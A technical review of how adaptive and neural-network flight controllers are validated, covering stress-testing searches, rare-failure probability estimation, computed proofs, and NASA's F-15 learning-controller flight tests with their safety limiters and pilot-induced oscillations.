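In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement-learning algorithm controls the simulated environment and looks for the likeliest series of disturbances that makes the controller fail. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) explain the procedure in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*:

1. Start the simulator in a chosen state.
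2. At each time step, choose a disturbance, advance the simulation and add the logarithm of the disturbance's likelihood to the score.
3. If the run ends without a failure, subtract a large penalty, which is smaller the closer the run came to failing.
4. Use the scores to choose better disturbances in later runs.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so more likely disturbances score higher. If gusts follow a bell curve, a gust of z standard deviations lowers the score by z²/2 points. Six gusts of one standard deviation lower it by 3 points in total, while one gust of three standard deviations followed by calm air lowers it by 4.5. If either sequence would destabilise the aircraft, the six moderate gusts score higher because they are about 4.5 times as likely.

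This search could suit an online-learning controller well, because a few early gusts might push the weights to values that make a later gust dangerous. When the search returns to an earlier point in a flight, the simulator would have to restore the controller's weights and running totals as well as the aircraft's motion.

Julian and colleagues tested a frozen network that steered a simulated Cessna along a taxiway using one small greyscale image per second from a wing camera. In 400 random simulations under various cloud conditions, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. They then searched for failures by altering pixel brightness within a set limit. For each image, a network verification tool calculated which pattern of changes would affect the steering most, so the search only had to choose the size and direction of the changes.

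The search found no failure with a limit of 0.027, but with 0.028 it found a series of 26 disturbances that steered the aircraft more than 10 metres off the centreline. With 0.035, it found a less obvious failure, in which the aircraft first turned right and then swung sharply left. Julian and colleagues worked out that the network was easiest to mislead in the gaps between the painted dashes of the centreline.

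The 400 random simulations are not a fair comparison because they had no altered pixels. For a fairer one, Julian and colleagues replaced the verification tool with the most effective of 5,000 random patterns for each image. With a limit of 0.035, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centreline, so most of the advantage over random testing came from calculating the worst pattern.

The search found a real weakness in the network, but its likelihoods do not show how often that weakness would matter. The published scores imply that a pixel change of 0.01 counts as one standard deviation. On that assumption, 26 consecutive disturbances of 0.028 are about 10⁴⁴ times less likely than 26 undisturbed images. The likelihood also depends only on the size of the change, so a calculated pattern scores the same as a random one of equal size that has much less effect. However, a puddle or glare can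 spoil several images in a row, so treating the disturbances as independent may make such a failure look too unlikely.

The search can also miss the most likely failure. With a limit of 0.035 and a choice of two disturbances per step, the best score was −148. When Julian and colleagues allowed six disturbances, the same algorithm found only a less likely failure, with a score of −250. A perfect search would have scored at least −148 again, because the six disturbances included the original two.

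### From a failure to its probability

Once engineers have found a failure region, they can estimate its probability by importance sampling. They deliberately draw many runs from the dangerous conditions, then give each failure less weight to correct for this. If f(x) is the probability of conditions x in real service and q(x) the probability with which the engineers drew them, the estimate from n runs is

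failure probability ≈ (1/n) × the sum of f(x)/q(x) over all failed runs

Suppose a search finds that a controller sometimes fails when a stabilator jams near full deflection, which happens in one damage case in 1,000. Engineers simulate 1,000 damage cases and put the jam into half of them. To correct for this, they weight each jam run by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and each other run by 0.999/0.5, or about 2. If 40 of the jam runs fail and all the others pass, the estimated failure probability is 40 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.00008, or 8 in 100,000. Ordinary random sampling of 1,000 cases would include only about one such jam.

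However, the estimate is very sensitive to the other 500 runs. One failure among them would add about 0.002, making the estimate 26 times as large. Even if all 500 pass, the zero-failure bound for those cases is 0.006, or 75 times the estimate. The engineers have measured the danger they already knew about much more precisely than the risk from other cases.

A badly chosen sampling distribution can also give a precise but wrong answer. Suppose an aircraft fails in upward gusts of more than four standard deviations or downward gusts of more than 3.5, but the search has found only the upward failures. The engineers then draw gusts from a bell curve centred on the upward threshold. About 450 runs give the probability of an upward failure to within roughly 10 percent, while plain sampling would need about 3.2 million. But the estimate is 3 in 100,000, and the true probability of failure in either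 direction is 26 in 100,000. The sample almost never includes dangerous downward gusts, so the calculated margin of error doesn't reflect the missing failures.

Engineers can draw a tenth of the runs from the operating distribution so that no weight exceeds 10. This limits the error in the estimate, but they would still need about 13,000 runs from that distribution to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a downward failure.

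Long simulations add another difficulty, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at every time step. Suppose a run has 2,000 independent random gusts and the engineers shift the average of each by a tenth of a standard deviation. The weights then typically vary by a factor of nearly 90 in either direction, and a few runs can dominate the estimate. This is a serious problem for learning controllers because a failure may depend on the whole history of the flight.

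Subset simulation approaches a rare failure in stages. Engineers simulate, say, 1,000 random flights and keep the 100 that came closest to failing. The computer then makes small random changes to the conditions of those flights, accepting only changes that are at least as close to failure and still follow the operating distribution. Once there are 1,000 such flights, the engineers again keep the worst 100. If each stage keeps a tenth, the probability after nine stages is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. This takes about 8,200 runs, whereas random sampling would need 3 billion runs without a failure to support the same figure.

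The reduction in runs depends on a good measure of closeness to failure. If flights near a hidden failure look healthy until the last moment, the early stages may discard them, and the estimate will be too low. The runs in each stage also resemble the ones they started from, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent runs. Like any random test campaign, the method assumes that the operating distribution and the simulator are correct.

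### When a search finds nothing

The zero-failure bound does not apply when a search finds no failures, because the bound requires independent runs drawn from the operating distribution, and a search selects its runs to find failures. In the example with weakened controls, the gradient search could make thousands of runs between 100 and 160 percent effectiveness without finding a failure. If a quarter of damage cases left the aircraft with less than half its normal control, the failure probability would still be at least 25 percent.

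Julian and colleagues found no failure at a limit of 0.027, but that result has the same weakness. Their tree search always started near the centre of the taxiway, and whether the disturbances caused a failure depended on where the aircraft crossed the dashes. A different start might have produced a failure at a lower limit. An unsuccessful search raises an engineer's confidence if the same method reliably finds faults planted in similar controllers, but quantifying that confidence requires a prior judgement about how many faults there were. Engineers who need a bound can follow the search with a separate set of random tests on the final design.

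Supporters of these methods have good reason to care less about estimating the probability of failure. The estimate can be wrong because of the assumed distribution, but engineers can replay a failed run, diagnose it and repeat it on a more realistic simulator. Thompson and colleagues accept that simulation-based testing "cannot guarantee that the system is safe", but argue that it is likely to find unsafe behaviour that formal methods miss when applied to simplified systems. They note that the undefined output could have been fatal on an aircraft. He and colleagues add that slow testing delays each new version of a design. If a controller will change next week, a statistical bound on the current version has little value, but engineers can easily fix a fault they find now.

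That argument is convincing during development but weaker for certification, because fixing ten faults doesn't show how many remain. An easily found fault may even be a bad sign about the rest of the code. Engineers may also slow down the adaptation to survive an extreme disturbance that the aircraft would never meet, and so lose performance after ordinary damage.

Recent research has concentrated on other kinds of system, and no work published in 2025 or 2026 seems to estimate the probability of rare failures for a flight controller whose weights change in flight. The closest recent example for a controller that learns in flight is Konatala and colleagues' worst-case search for the Citation, which did not estimate a failure probability. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* (He, Yu and colleagues) applies statistical failure analysis to an autonomous aircraft system,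 but the system uses a deep neural network for autonomy rather than a network that adapts to damage. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a flight model with uncertain parameters to identify unsafe test scenarios in advance. Its method warns of danger during a test and does not search for failures beforehand.

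## Can a computed proof cover every case?

Within a mathematical model, a computed proof can show that a property holds for every state in a set, such as every pitch rate between −10 and 10 degrees per second. Random testing can put an upper bound on how often a controller fails, and a guided search can find some of the failures, but neither can rule out a failure between the tested points.

Two studies apply this idea to adaptive flight controllers. One allows for almost any damage but largely assumes that the learning works, while the other includes the learning but covers only damage specified in advance.

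### Searching for a certificate

The Lyapunov proof for the simplest adaptive controller depended on someone finding the right energy-like function. *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Tiwari, 2010) automates that search. Because there are infinitely many possible functions, Tiwari's method, called bounded verification, fixes the function's form in advance as a template, and the computer searches only for the numbers that complete it.

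The model covers the roll, pitch and yaw rates of an aircraft with a direct adaptive controller of the F-15's type. The controller inverts a linear model of the healthy aircraft, which cancels the healthy dynamics and leaves an unknown term for the damage. Each axis then has two equations:

e' = −Kp e − Ki z + w

z' = e

Here e is the tracking error, z is its running total, and Kp and Ki are fixed gains. The quantity w is the network's output minus the damage effect it should cancel, so w is zero if the network has learned perfectly. Tiwari uses three templates:

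- Assumption: w² never exceeds a.
- Guarantee: e² always returns to c or below.
- Certificate: V = e² + b z².

The computer then has to decide whether there exist positive numbers a, b, c and ε such that, for all values of e, z and w, V falls faster than ε per second whenever w² ≤ a and e² > c. V cannot go below zero, so the error can't stay above the limit for longer than V/ε seconds. The error may exceed the limit again later, but it must always return to within the limit.

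A program called QEPCAD, which solves such formulas, returned a = 1, b = 10, c = 1 and ε = 1. A certificate is easy to check by hand, because the two equations give

V' = −2Kp e² + 2(b − Ki) e z + 2 e w

The running total z can be arbitrarily large, so the middle term can outweigh the others unless b equals Ki. With Tiwari's listed gains, Ki is 12.25 for roll, 6.25 for pitch and 4 for yaw, so b = 10 fails on all three axes. Setting b = Ki on each axis repairs the proof. V then falls by at least 3.6 per second on the yaw axis, which has the weakest gains, and faster on the other two.

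Tiwari next tried to show that the error falls below a fixed multiple of w, whatever the size of w. QEPCAD found no solution, because V can fall arbitrarily slowly. It did prove a weaker version, in which e² falls to 0.05 w², at least in the limit. The same hand calculation gives a factor of 0.041 for roll, 0.08 for pitch and 0.125 for yaw, so the published 0.05 fits only roll.

Neither proof includes the learning rule. Both hold for any damage and any weights, but the first assumes that w stays small, which is what the learning is supposed to achieve. If the network learns the wrong correction, w is large and its guarantee no longer holds or becomes too loose to be useful.

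A third proof does include the learning rule. It shows that the errors and weights settle if the damage and the network's inputs stay constant. Tiwari calls the condition on the inputs a strong assumption. They depend on the aircraft's rotation rates and control surfaces, so holding them constant excludes the manoeuvres from which the network learns. For a network with one weight, the standard stability test reduces to

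Kp Ki + g β² > 0

where g is the learning rate and β the constant input. This is true for any positive learning rate, including the 10,000 that Tiwari used in simulation. Like the proof made by hand, this one leaves out delay, so it gives no warning of how small the phase margin can be at such a rate.

The analysis was more useful for exposing a weakness in indirect adaptation. The models of NASA's indirect and hybrid controllers estimated the aircraft's parameters with recursive least squares, an algorithm that corrects its estimates after each measurement. Tiwari constructed a case in which the measurements contain no information about the error in the estimates, so the algorithm never corrects it. With 0.1 percent random variation in the inputs, a 10 percent error remained after 10,000 updates, or about two minutes at the F-15's update rate. The controllers operated close to this case,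 and multiplying the data by a large factor improved their performance.

### A worst-case bound for an adaptive F-16

Wagner, Henrion and Hromčík (2020), in *Measures and LMIs for Adaptive Control Validation*, calculate an upper limit on the error that an adaptive controller can leave at the end of a manoeuvre. Their model of an F-16's pitch motion has four states: angle of attack, pitch rate, the running total of the tracking error and one adaptive weight. The method works as follows:

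1. Describe each possible flight by how much time it spends in each part of the state space. This description is called an occupation measure.
2. Rewrite the equations of motion as conditions on these measures. The conditions are linear even if the original equations are not, but there are infinitely many unknowns.
3. Replace each measure with a finite list of its moments, which are averages of products such as angle of attack squared times weight. A list can belong to a real measure only if certain matrices built from it have no negative eigenvalues. Such a condition is called a linear matrix inequality, or LMI.
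4. Find the list with the largest final error. Some lists that meet the conditions match no real flight, so the answer can overestimate the worst error but not underestimate it. Adding higher moments eliminates more of these lists and tightens the bound.

The aircraft could start with any angle of attack within 10 degrees of zero and any pitch rate within 10 degrees per second. The controller passed if the squared error in angle of attack at the end was at most 0.003. Wagner and colleagues compared a conventional fixed-gain controller with the same controller plus adaptation. These are the tightest bounds they obtained, with the computing time for each:

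| Condition | Fixed gains | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy aircraft | 0.00000125 (2 minutes) | 0.00000147 (43 minutes) |
| Controls at 40% effect, with a disturbance near zero angle of attack | 0.0036 (11 minutes) | 0.0007 (2.7 hours) |
| Controls at 40% effect, with sideslip and a commanded angle of attack | 0.19 (2 minutes) | 0.00298 (15 hours) |

The adaptive controller passed in all three conditions, though only just in the third, where the bound was more than 10¹¹ times the simulated error of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The fixed-gain controller did not get a passing bound in the second and third conditions. A bound that is too high to pass does not show that a controller fails, but simulations of the third condition confirmed that some flights with fixed gains were unstable.

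For the healthy aircraft, the largest squared error in simulation was 0.00000237, which is above both computed upper bounds. A valid upper bound can't be lower than an error that occurs in the same model. Rounding in the solver or a difference in scaling might explain the discrepancy, and the error and both bounds are far below the pass limit. But the main advantage of a proof is certainty, so engineers would need to check the solver's answer exactly before relying on it.

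Wagner and colleagues argue that Monte Carlo testing becomes intractable for complex controllers and can miss unstable regions. Their comparison does not show this. The test they call Monte Carlo uses a grid of evenly spaced starting points, and it did find the unstable flights. They do not report how many runs they made or how long the runs took. At one second per run, the 15 hours spent on the third proof would allow a grid of about 230 by 230 starting points. Unlike the proof, however, that grid would leave gaps between the points.

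The proof covers every starting point in the range, but only for one level of control effectiveness. If damage left the controls with 35 percent of their effect, engineers would need a new proof. They could treat effectiveness as another variable, but each added variable greatly increases the number of moments. The F-16 problem has five variables, including time, which gives 3,003 moments at the highest order used. If it had 23 adaptive weights, like the F-15, instead of one, there would be about 348 million.

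### Bounding a frozen network

Most research on verifying neural networks concerns frozen ones. The basic problem is to find limits on a network's output that hold whenever each input stays between a given minimum and maximum. The set of inputs within these ranges is called a box. Many of these networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero.

For example, let x be an aircraft's deviation from its commanded pitch angle, somewhere between −1 and 1 degree. A network with two ReLU units computes the correction

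u = −2 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(−x)

Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so u must lie between −2 and 2. This method, called interval bound propagation, covers every input in the box with one calculation.

Verifying the aircraft with its controller takes more than this, because each correction changes the next input. Engineers have to calculate the reachable set, which is all the states the aircraft can enter. Suppose the next deviation is x + 0.25u. Since this network's output is always −2x, each step halves the deviation. But interval arithmetic treats x and u as unrelated. It adds the ranges ±1 and ±0.5 to get ±1.5, which includes the case where x is 1 and u is 2, even though that never happens. The next step starts from this inflated range and inflates it again. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, identifies this compounding as a basic difficulty of feedback loops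 that contain networks.

More precise methods track how the output depends on the input. In the example, the network's output u always lies between the straight lines −2x − 1 and −2x + 1. The next deviation is then within 0.25 of 0.5x, which gives a range of ±0.75.

| Method | Range after one step | Range after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | ±0.5 | ±0.001 |
| Straight-line bounds | ±0.75 | ±0.06 |
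| Intervals | ±1.5 | ±58 |

Engineers can also split the box. The network is exactly linear on either side of zero, so one cut there makes the straight-line bounds exact. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading tool that automates this. It calculates straight-line bounds, splits any box whose result is inconclusive and repeats, processing tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. Splitting takes much more computation when there are many inputs, since halving the range of each of ten inputs gives 1,024 boxes. As Everett notes, solving the problem exactly for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so all known methods can take exponentially long in the worst case.

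A barrier certificate is a function that is above some threshold in every unsafe state and below it in every starting state. If no single step can take the system from below the threshold to above it, the system never becomes unsafe, so the proof does not have to follow the aircraft through time. In the example, the function can be the size of the deviation, with a threshold of 1 degree. When x is between 0 and 1, u is between −2 and 0, so the next deviation is between −0.5 and 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the same bounds hold with the signs reversed. Plain intervals on two boxes therefore prove that the deviation never exceeds 1 degree, although on one box they gave ±58 after ten steps. For a real aircraft, the hard part is finding a suitable function.

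### Probabilities from verified bounds

A guarantee against every disturbance in a range can be too demanding, because it must hold for a one-in-a-billion sequence of disturbances as well as for common ones. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved that aircraft following a network's advice would stay apart if their accelerations stayed within set limits. When they relaxed the limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

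In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) therefore calculated an upper bound on the probability of a near mid-air collision. They divided the state space into cells and used a verification tool to find every piece of advice the networks could give in each cell. Then they worked backwards from the collision cells. For each cell, they assumed that the networks would give the worst advice possible there and that each random acceleration would lead to the worst cell it could reach. They repeated the calculation until the values converged, which gave a bound for every cell.

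In a simplified version with 340,000 cells, over-approximation pushed the bound on the collision probability up to 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. Splitting the critical cells until there were 12 million cells reduced the bound to 0.027. The full version took ten days on nine processor cores and gave a bound of 0.0605 for the most dangerous starting cell with 40 seconds to go. In that cell, the other aircraft was about 200 metres below and both were descending fast.

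Katz and colleagues also ran 1,000 random simulations from each of a number of starting points and got similar but slightly lower probabilities. The simulations were evidently good estimates, but only the calculation covers the points in between. Its result still depends on an assumed distribution, as a random campaign's does. Here, the assumption is that the aircraft accelerates against the network's advice 20 percent of the time. The calculated probability also applies only to dangerous encounters, so it isn't directly comparable with a rate per flight hour.

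### How large and realistic are the systems?

Verification tools work best on small networks and simple equations, so developers often redesign the controller to make a proof possible. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* for a simulated spacecraft that docks with another. In many regions, the original network first steered away from the target, so the property they wanted to prove was false. They cut each of its two hidden layers from 256 units to 20, trained it from starting points within 5 metres instead of 150, and changed the training to reward direct approaches.

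They then used simplified measures of the spacecraft's speed and its distance from the target to prove that one or the other always falls within 12 steps. The proof took 72 minutes for the hardest of the 71 regions. It does not guarantee docking, because the spacecraft might slow down, approach and then turn away. Mandal and colleagues obtained a stronger guarantee by training a second network to serve as a certificate that the spacecraft docks without breaking the speed limit. Their attempts to calculate reachable sets failed.

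More realistic aerodynamics can quickly make verification difficult. In the case study *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to verify a centimetre-scale drone modelled on a gliding seed. The model had six states, two dimensions and no turbulence, and the network had only 11 hidden units, but the reachability tool still could not handle the full equations. Even after the team simplified the equations, the calculated sets grew exponentially until the program crashed. The team had to use time steps of 0.01 seconds and split the starting set, and some calculations took over eight hours.

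Kessler and colleagues proved that one of two networks would bring the drone within 2 length units of its target line after 20 seconds. The starting height could be anywhere between 1.43 and 4.29 units, but every other state variable had to start at one exact value. They also checked each network in isolation, but could prove that it always pitches the drone down only when the drone is at least 27 to 46 units above the line, depending on the network. They consider these limits too wide to be useful. An adaptive flight controller must also handle three-dimensional flight, gusts, damage and changing network weights.

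### When the weights change

A proof for a frozen network applies to one set of weights, but the F-15's software replaced its weights 80 times a second. In the tool that Li and colleagues describe, a network's weights are constants. Engineers could enter them as variables, but the network would then multiply variables together, which loosens the straight-line bounds. The proof would also need far more boxes, because halving the range of each of the F-15's 23 weights multiplies the number of boxes by 8.4 million. If the ten-day collision calculation grew in proportion, it would take 230,000 years.

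*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents a procedure for repairing a controller after a reachability proof fails. The procedure uses the failed proof to work out which conditions the repaired controller must satisfy. This would help engineers redesign a network between tests, but a network that learns in flight changes after each measurement, whether or not a proof has failed.

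One way round the problem is to limit the weights and prove safety for every value within the limits. In the pitch example, a learned weight w could replace both 2s, so that u = −wx. The next deviation is then (1 − 0.25w)x, so the deviation cannot grow as long as the software keeps w between 0 and 8, even if the learning rule is faulty. With more than one state, the proof has to cover every sequence of weights, because switching rapidly between individually stable settings can destabilise a system.

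This approach cannot show that learning rescues a damaged aircraft. If every sequence of weights within the limits is safe, then a controller whose weights never change is also safe, though it might follow commands less closely. Suppose damage makes an uncorrected deviation grow by a factor of 3.5 per step. The weight then has to be between 10 and 18, and no value in that range is safe for the healthy aircraft. The controller has to move the weight from the healthy aircraft's safe range into the damaged aircraft's range before the deviation gets too large, so a proof has to include the learning rule.

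Limiting the weights is better suited to showing that adaptation does not harm a healthy aircraft. Engineers know the dynamics of a healthy aircraft far better than those of a damaged one, and a proof for all permitted weights could replace much of the 3 billion hours of healthy flight that random testing would need. The proof would have to account for delays, and this might force the designer to set tighter limits on the weights, leaving the controller less able to cope with damage.

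Engineers can also verify the learning rule together with the aircraft. Wagner and colleagues did this for one weight and fixed damage, and Tiwari did it for constant inputs. A third option, which Tiwari suggests, is to check a certificate's conditions during flight.

### Proofs and simulations both depend on models

Simulations and computed proofs both apply to a model rather than the real aircraft, although this is the usual objection to proofs. A proof can cover more of the uncertainty in a quantity such as delay, because it can let the delay take any value in a range and even change at each step. Each simulation run tests only one pattern of delays.

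But the models in these proofs are simpler than the ones engineers can simulate. Wagner and colleagues reduced the number of adaptive weights from three to one, replaced an absolute value in the learning rule with a square and left out the actuators. Kessler and colleagues simplified the aerodynamics so that their tool could run. A desktop simulation could have kept these details. A proof removes doubt about untested cases, but the simplifications often add doubt about the model's accuracy. That doubt limits what engineers can conclude, as it does after Monte Carlo testing.

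Some useful properties can be proved without a model of the aircraft. The F-15 research model failed because its roll network passed an unchecked number to an exponential function. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, the exponential overflows when its input exceeds about 709. Interval bounds on the network's code could show whether any permitted sensor reading leads to such an input, without simulating a flight.

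Engineers can limit the output of a learning network in the same way. If a network adds up six inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the software keeps every weight between −10 and 10, its correction can never exceed 60 units. That holds for any damage and any flight history, provided the software enforces both limits. NASA simulated sudden large network commands to check the loads on the F-15's structure. Engineers can use a bound of this kind to work out how large a command such a test has to include.

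## What have flight tests of learning controllers shown?

Flight tests expose a controller to the real aircraft, including its delays and its pilot. They are too few to establish a failure rate, but they can reveal problems that simulations missed. Adaptive controllers were flying decades before any of them used neural networks, and a 1967 accident still shapes opinion of them.

### The X-15 accident

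NASA and the US Air Force used the X-15 rocket plane for research at very high speeds and altitudes. On 15 November 1967, the third X-15 broke up during its descent, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. The plane's adaptive controller, the MH-96, had no neural network. It kept the feedback gains as high as possible and lowered them when it detected the steady oscillation that too much gain produces.

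In the accident board's account, an electrical disturbance during the climb degraded the controls and added to Adams's workload. He then let the nose drift away from the direction of flight, which the board attributed to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. The aircraft entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It recovered, but the controller then went into a sustained pitch oscillation, which kept the controller from lowering its gain as the air grew denser. The growing loads broke the aircraft apart.

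In 2010, the control theorists Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky re-examined the flight and argued from simulations that an adaptive controller designed with later stability theory could have coped with the disturbance. If so, the fault lay in how the MH-96 adapted rather than in adaptation itself. A simulation can't show whether Adams would have corrected his heading with a different controller.

Nguyen cites the crash as an example of lost robustness, which fits the final oscillation but not the events that led to the spin. Burken and Larson (2009) say in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* that research on adaptive control diminished because of the crash.

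### The F-15's first networks

NASA and Boeing introduced neural networks on the F-15 in stages. Engineers had trained the first network on wind-tunnel data to supply the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, which measure how strongly the aircraft responds to the airflow and to its control surfaces. According to Tech Briefs, this network first flew with its weights fixed and its outputs only recorded. Later, a controller used the outputs to calculate its gains in flight, and the pilot could quickly switch back to conventional control.

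These tests ended in April 1999. FlightGlobal reports 15 flights, covering speeds of Mach 0.6 to 1.2 and altitudes of about 4,900 to 10,400 metres. The manoeuvres included simple back-and-forth stick movements in pitch and roll. The controller achieved good handling, but the flights provided no evidence about learning.

According to Williams's *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, the project's larger aims included stabilising an aircraft after unforeseen damage. The online-learning network that flew by 2003 was a cautious step towards this, since the controller did not use what the network learned. Such passive flights let engineers check a network's estimates against real data at little risk, but they can't reveal an unstable feedback loop because the network's output never reaches the control surfaces.

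### Protecting the aircraft from the network

The second-generation network did affect the control surfaces. It ran on a single processor with no backup, while the conventional controller ran on four redundant computers. The team therefore assumed that the network's output could jump to a large, wrong value at any moment and stay there. The pilots would accept a change in acceleration of at most 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways when the network was disconnected.

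Larson and colleagues describe a first monitor that disconnected the network whenever the aircraft left a permitted envelope. The envelope covered speeds from Mach 0.55 to 0.95 and altitudes from about 4,600 to 10,700 metres. The narrower version limited the aircraft to 2.1 g, a roll rate of 75 degrees per second and a bank angle of 90 degrees. The wider version allowed up to 5 g, 300 degrees per second and any bank angle.

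In simulation, this monitor acted too late. After a sudden pitch-up command, it disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the monitor never triggered at all. The team added a second monitor, called a floating limiter, which works on the network's commands instead of the aircraft's response:

1. The limiter keeps a window around the network's current command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the actuators can follow.
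2. The window moves with the command, but much more slowly.
3. If the command keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window. The limiter then slows it to the window's own speed and stops the learning.
4. If the command stays at the edge for 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the software switches to the conventional controller.

With the floating limiter, the same simulated pitch fault produced a peak of about 2.3 g. In another simulation, with imitated wing damage and no limiter, the fault produced 11 g and more than twice the design load on the forward fuselage. The limiter reduced the peak to about 2.5 g and kept the load below the 80 percent limit.

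This protection kept the pilot from pulling the stick back faster than the window moved. In simulations of the largest failures, the limiter also sometimes disconnected the network almost as soon as the network was engaged. Burken and Larson count 14 disconnections by the limiter but do not say how many followed a real fault.

The team also had to set the window's speed for each type and size of failure. Just after a stabilator jammed at its normal position, the window in pitch moved 50 times as fast as it had before. The team could tune the settings this way because it had chosen the failures. An aircraft with unforeseen damage would need one setting that works for every failure, or some way to recognise the damage.

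Burken and Larson report that the team also tried to establish stability with Lyapunov methods, but the result was inconclusive. They conclude that verification relied on limiting the size of the network's commands. Such limits were a sensible way to make research flights safe, since the engineers did not have to predict what the network would learn. The limits protected the structure, but a controller can keep an aircraft within every load limit and still make it difficult to fly.

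### Flying with a jammed stabilator

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes 2006 tests in which two pilots used the second-generation controller to fly in close formation with another aircraft. The three failures tested held the left stabilator at its normal position for level flight, 2 degrees away from it, or 4 degrees away. Once the aircraft had settled, it responded to small stick movements in practically the same way under all three failures.

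The pilots used the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent handling to 10 for an aircraft that cannot be controlled. Ratings from 1 to 3 form the best of three levels. With no failure, both pilots gave the precise part of the task a 2. These are their ratings with the failures:

| Stabilator position | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
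| Normal | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees off | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees off | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees off | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees off | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The adaptation brought no consistent improvement. In the two cases that pilot B rated 7, he experienced pilot-induced oscillations, in which a pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it oscillating. Pilot A did not have this problem in roll, and he said that with the stabilator 2 degrees off, the aircraft felt much like the undamaged one. Measurements from that flight support his assessment. Adaptation raised the frequency at which the aircraft responded most strongly in pitch from 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second, which a pilot feels as a quicker response, and cut the unwanted roll from pitch commands by about 30 percent.

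The team wanted to show an improvement of one whole handling level, but this was hard because the pilots coped with the failure better than expected. Pilot A's rating without adaptation improved from 5 to 3 between his first and second attempts. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes think that both pilots learned to move the stick diagonally, which partly cancelled the unwanted roll. If pilot A had flown his second attempt with adaptation, the improvement from practice could easily have been mistaken for a benefit of the network.

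Adaptation worked better when changed canard movements imitated wing damage by making the aircraft less stable. Burken and colleagues report that it generally improved pitch control significantly in these tests. With the same learning rule, the network was useful for one group of failures and sometimes harmful for another.

### What caused the oscillations

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillations to particular weights. In one of the two bad cases, the pitch network multiplied the roll command by a weight of 0.33. This helped cancel the unwanted pitching when the pilot moved the stick sideways, but it also made the roll response drop sharply when the pilot moved the stick faster than about 0.7 cycles per second. Setting the weight to zero in a linear model made the roll response look normal again but increased the unwanted pitching.

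Changing one weight in the roll network could have solved the problem. In the model, moving it from −0.15 to −0.5, the limit the engineers had set, restored the roll response with no apparent drawback. But even during the oscillation, the errors that drove this weight stayed inside its dead zone, which was sized for a healthy aircraft, so the network did not make the change.

Safety limits may also have reduced the benefits in pitch. One pitch weight generally reached its limit during the formation task, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest that a higher limit might have improved tracking. The dead zone and the weight limit made the controller easier to trust on a healthy aircraft but restricted what it could do after a failure.

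The three stabilator positions should have felt almost the same, but pilot B encountered the oscillation in only two of them, and pilot A did not encounter it in either of those two. The network's weights were different at the end of each flight because the pilots and their movements differed. This dependence on flight history makes learning controllers hard to test, and here it changed a rating from 4 to 7.

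### Had simulation predicted them?

No published account shows that anyone predicted the oscillations before the flights. Piloted simulations before the flights had shown notable improvements in handling after failures. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes compare the flights with a linear model, which matches fairly well for the damaged aircraft without adaptation. To study the adaptation, however, they held the weights constant at the values recorded at the end of each formation task. The oscillations could then be explained with the model, but predicting them would have required computing the weights as well.

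The engineers saw warning signs in simulation. According to Burken and colleagues, the controller performed poorly early in its design because of delays and because some of the network's inputs rose and fell with the errors it was learning from. The team responded by giving each input its own settings, tuned in simulation for particular failures, which treated the symptom but not the underlying problem. These settings included a dead zone for each input, one of which later blocked the roll network's learning.

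Larson and colleagues mention a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in simulations with the largest stabilator failures, but they were testing the revised controller, which came after the 2006 flights. The close match they found when they replayed recorded stick movements also leaves the question open, because those movements could not change in response to the simulated aircraft.

A larger Monte Carlo campaign with scripted stick movements would probably have missed the problem too, because the oscillation occurred only when a pilot reacted to the aircraft. Two of the six rated combinations of pilot and failure received a 7, so finding the oscillation didn't require thousands of runs. Engineers could include a mathematical model of a pilot and vary its reaction time and aggressiveness, but the campaign's results would then also depend on whether real pilots behave like the model.

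### The redesigned controller

Burken and colleagues identify a self-reinforcing oscillation in the second-generation design. Commands took four or five computing steps, about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, to pass between the network and the flight computer. The delay created tracking errors, and the network responded by raising a weight on the fixed-gain controller's output. This effectively raised the gain and made the aircraft oscillate. The oscillation increased the error, so the weight grew even faster, and the oscillation could continue even after the pilot stopped moving the stick.

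The revised version, Generation 2a, removed that input, which ended the circular dependency. It also used sideslip, the angle at which air meets the aircraft from the side, to improve control in yaw. A slow decay kept unneeded weights small, and one dead zone per axis replaced the separate ones. In roll, learning now started at an error of 2 degrees per second.

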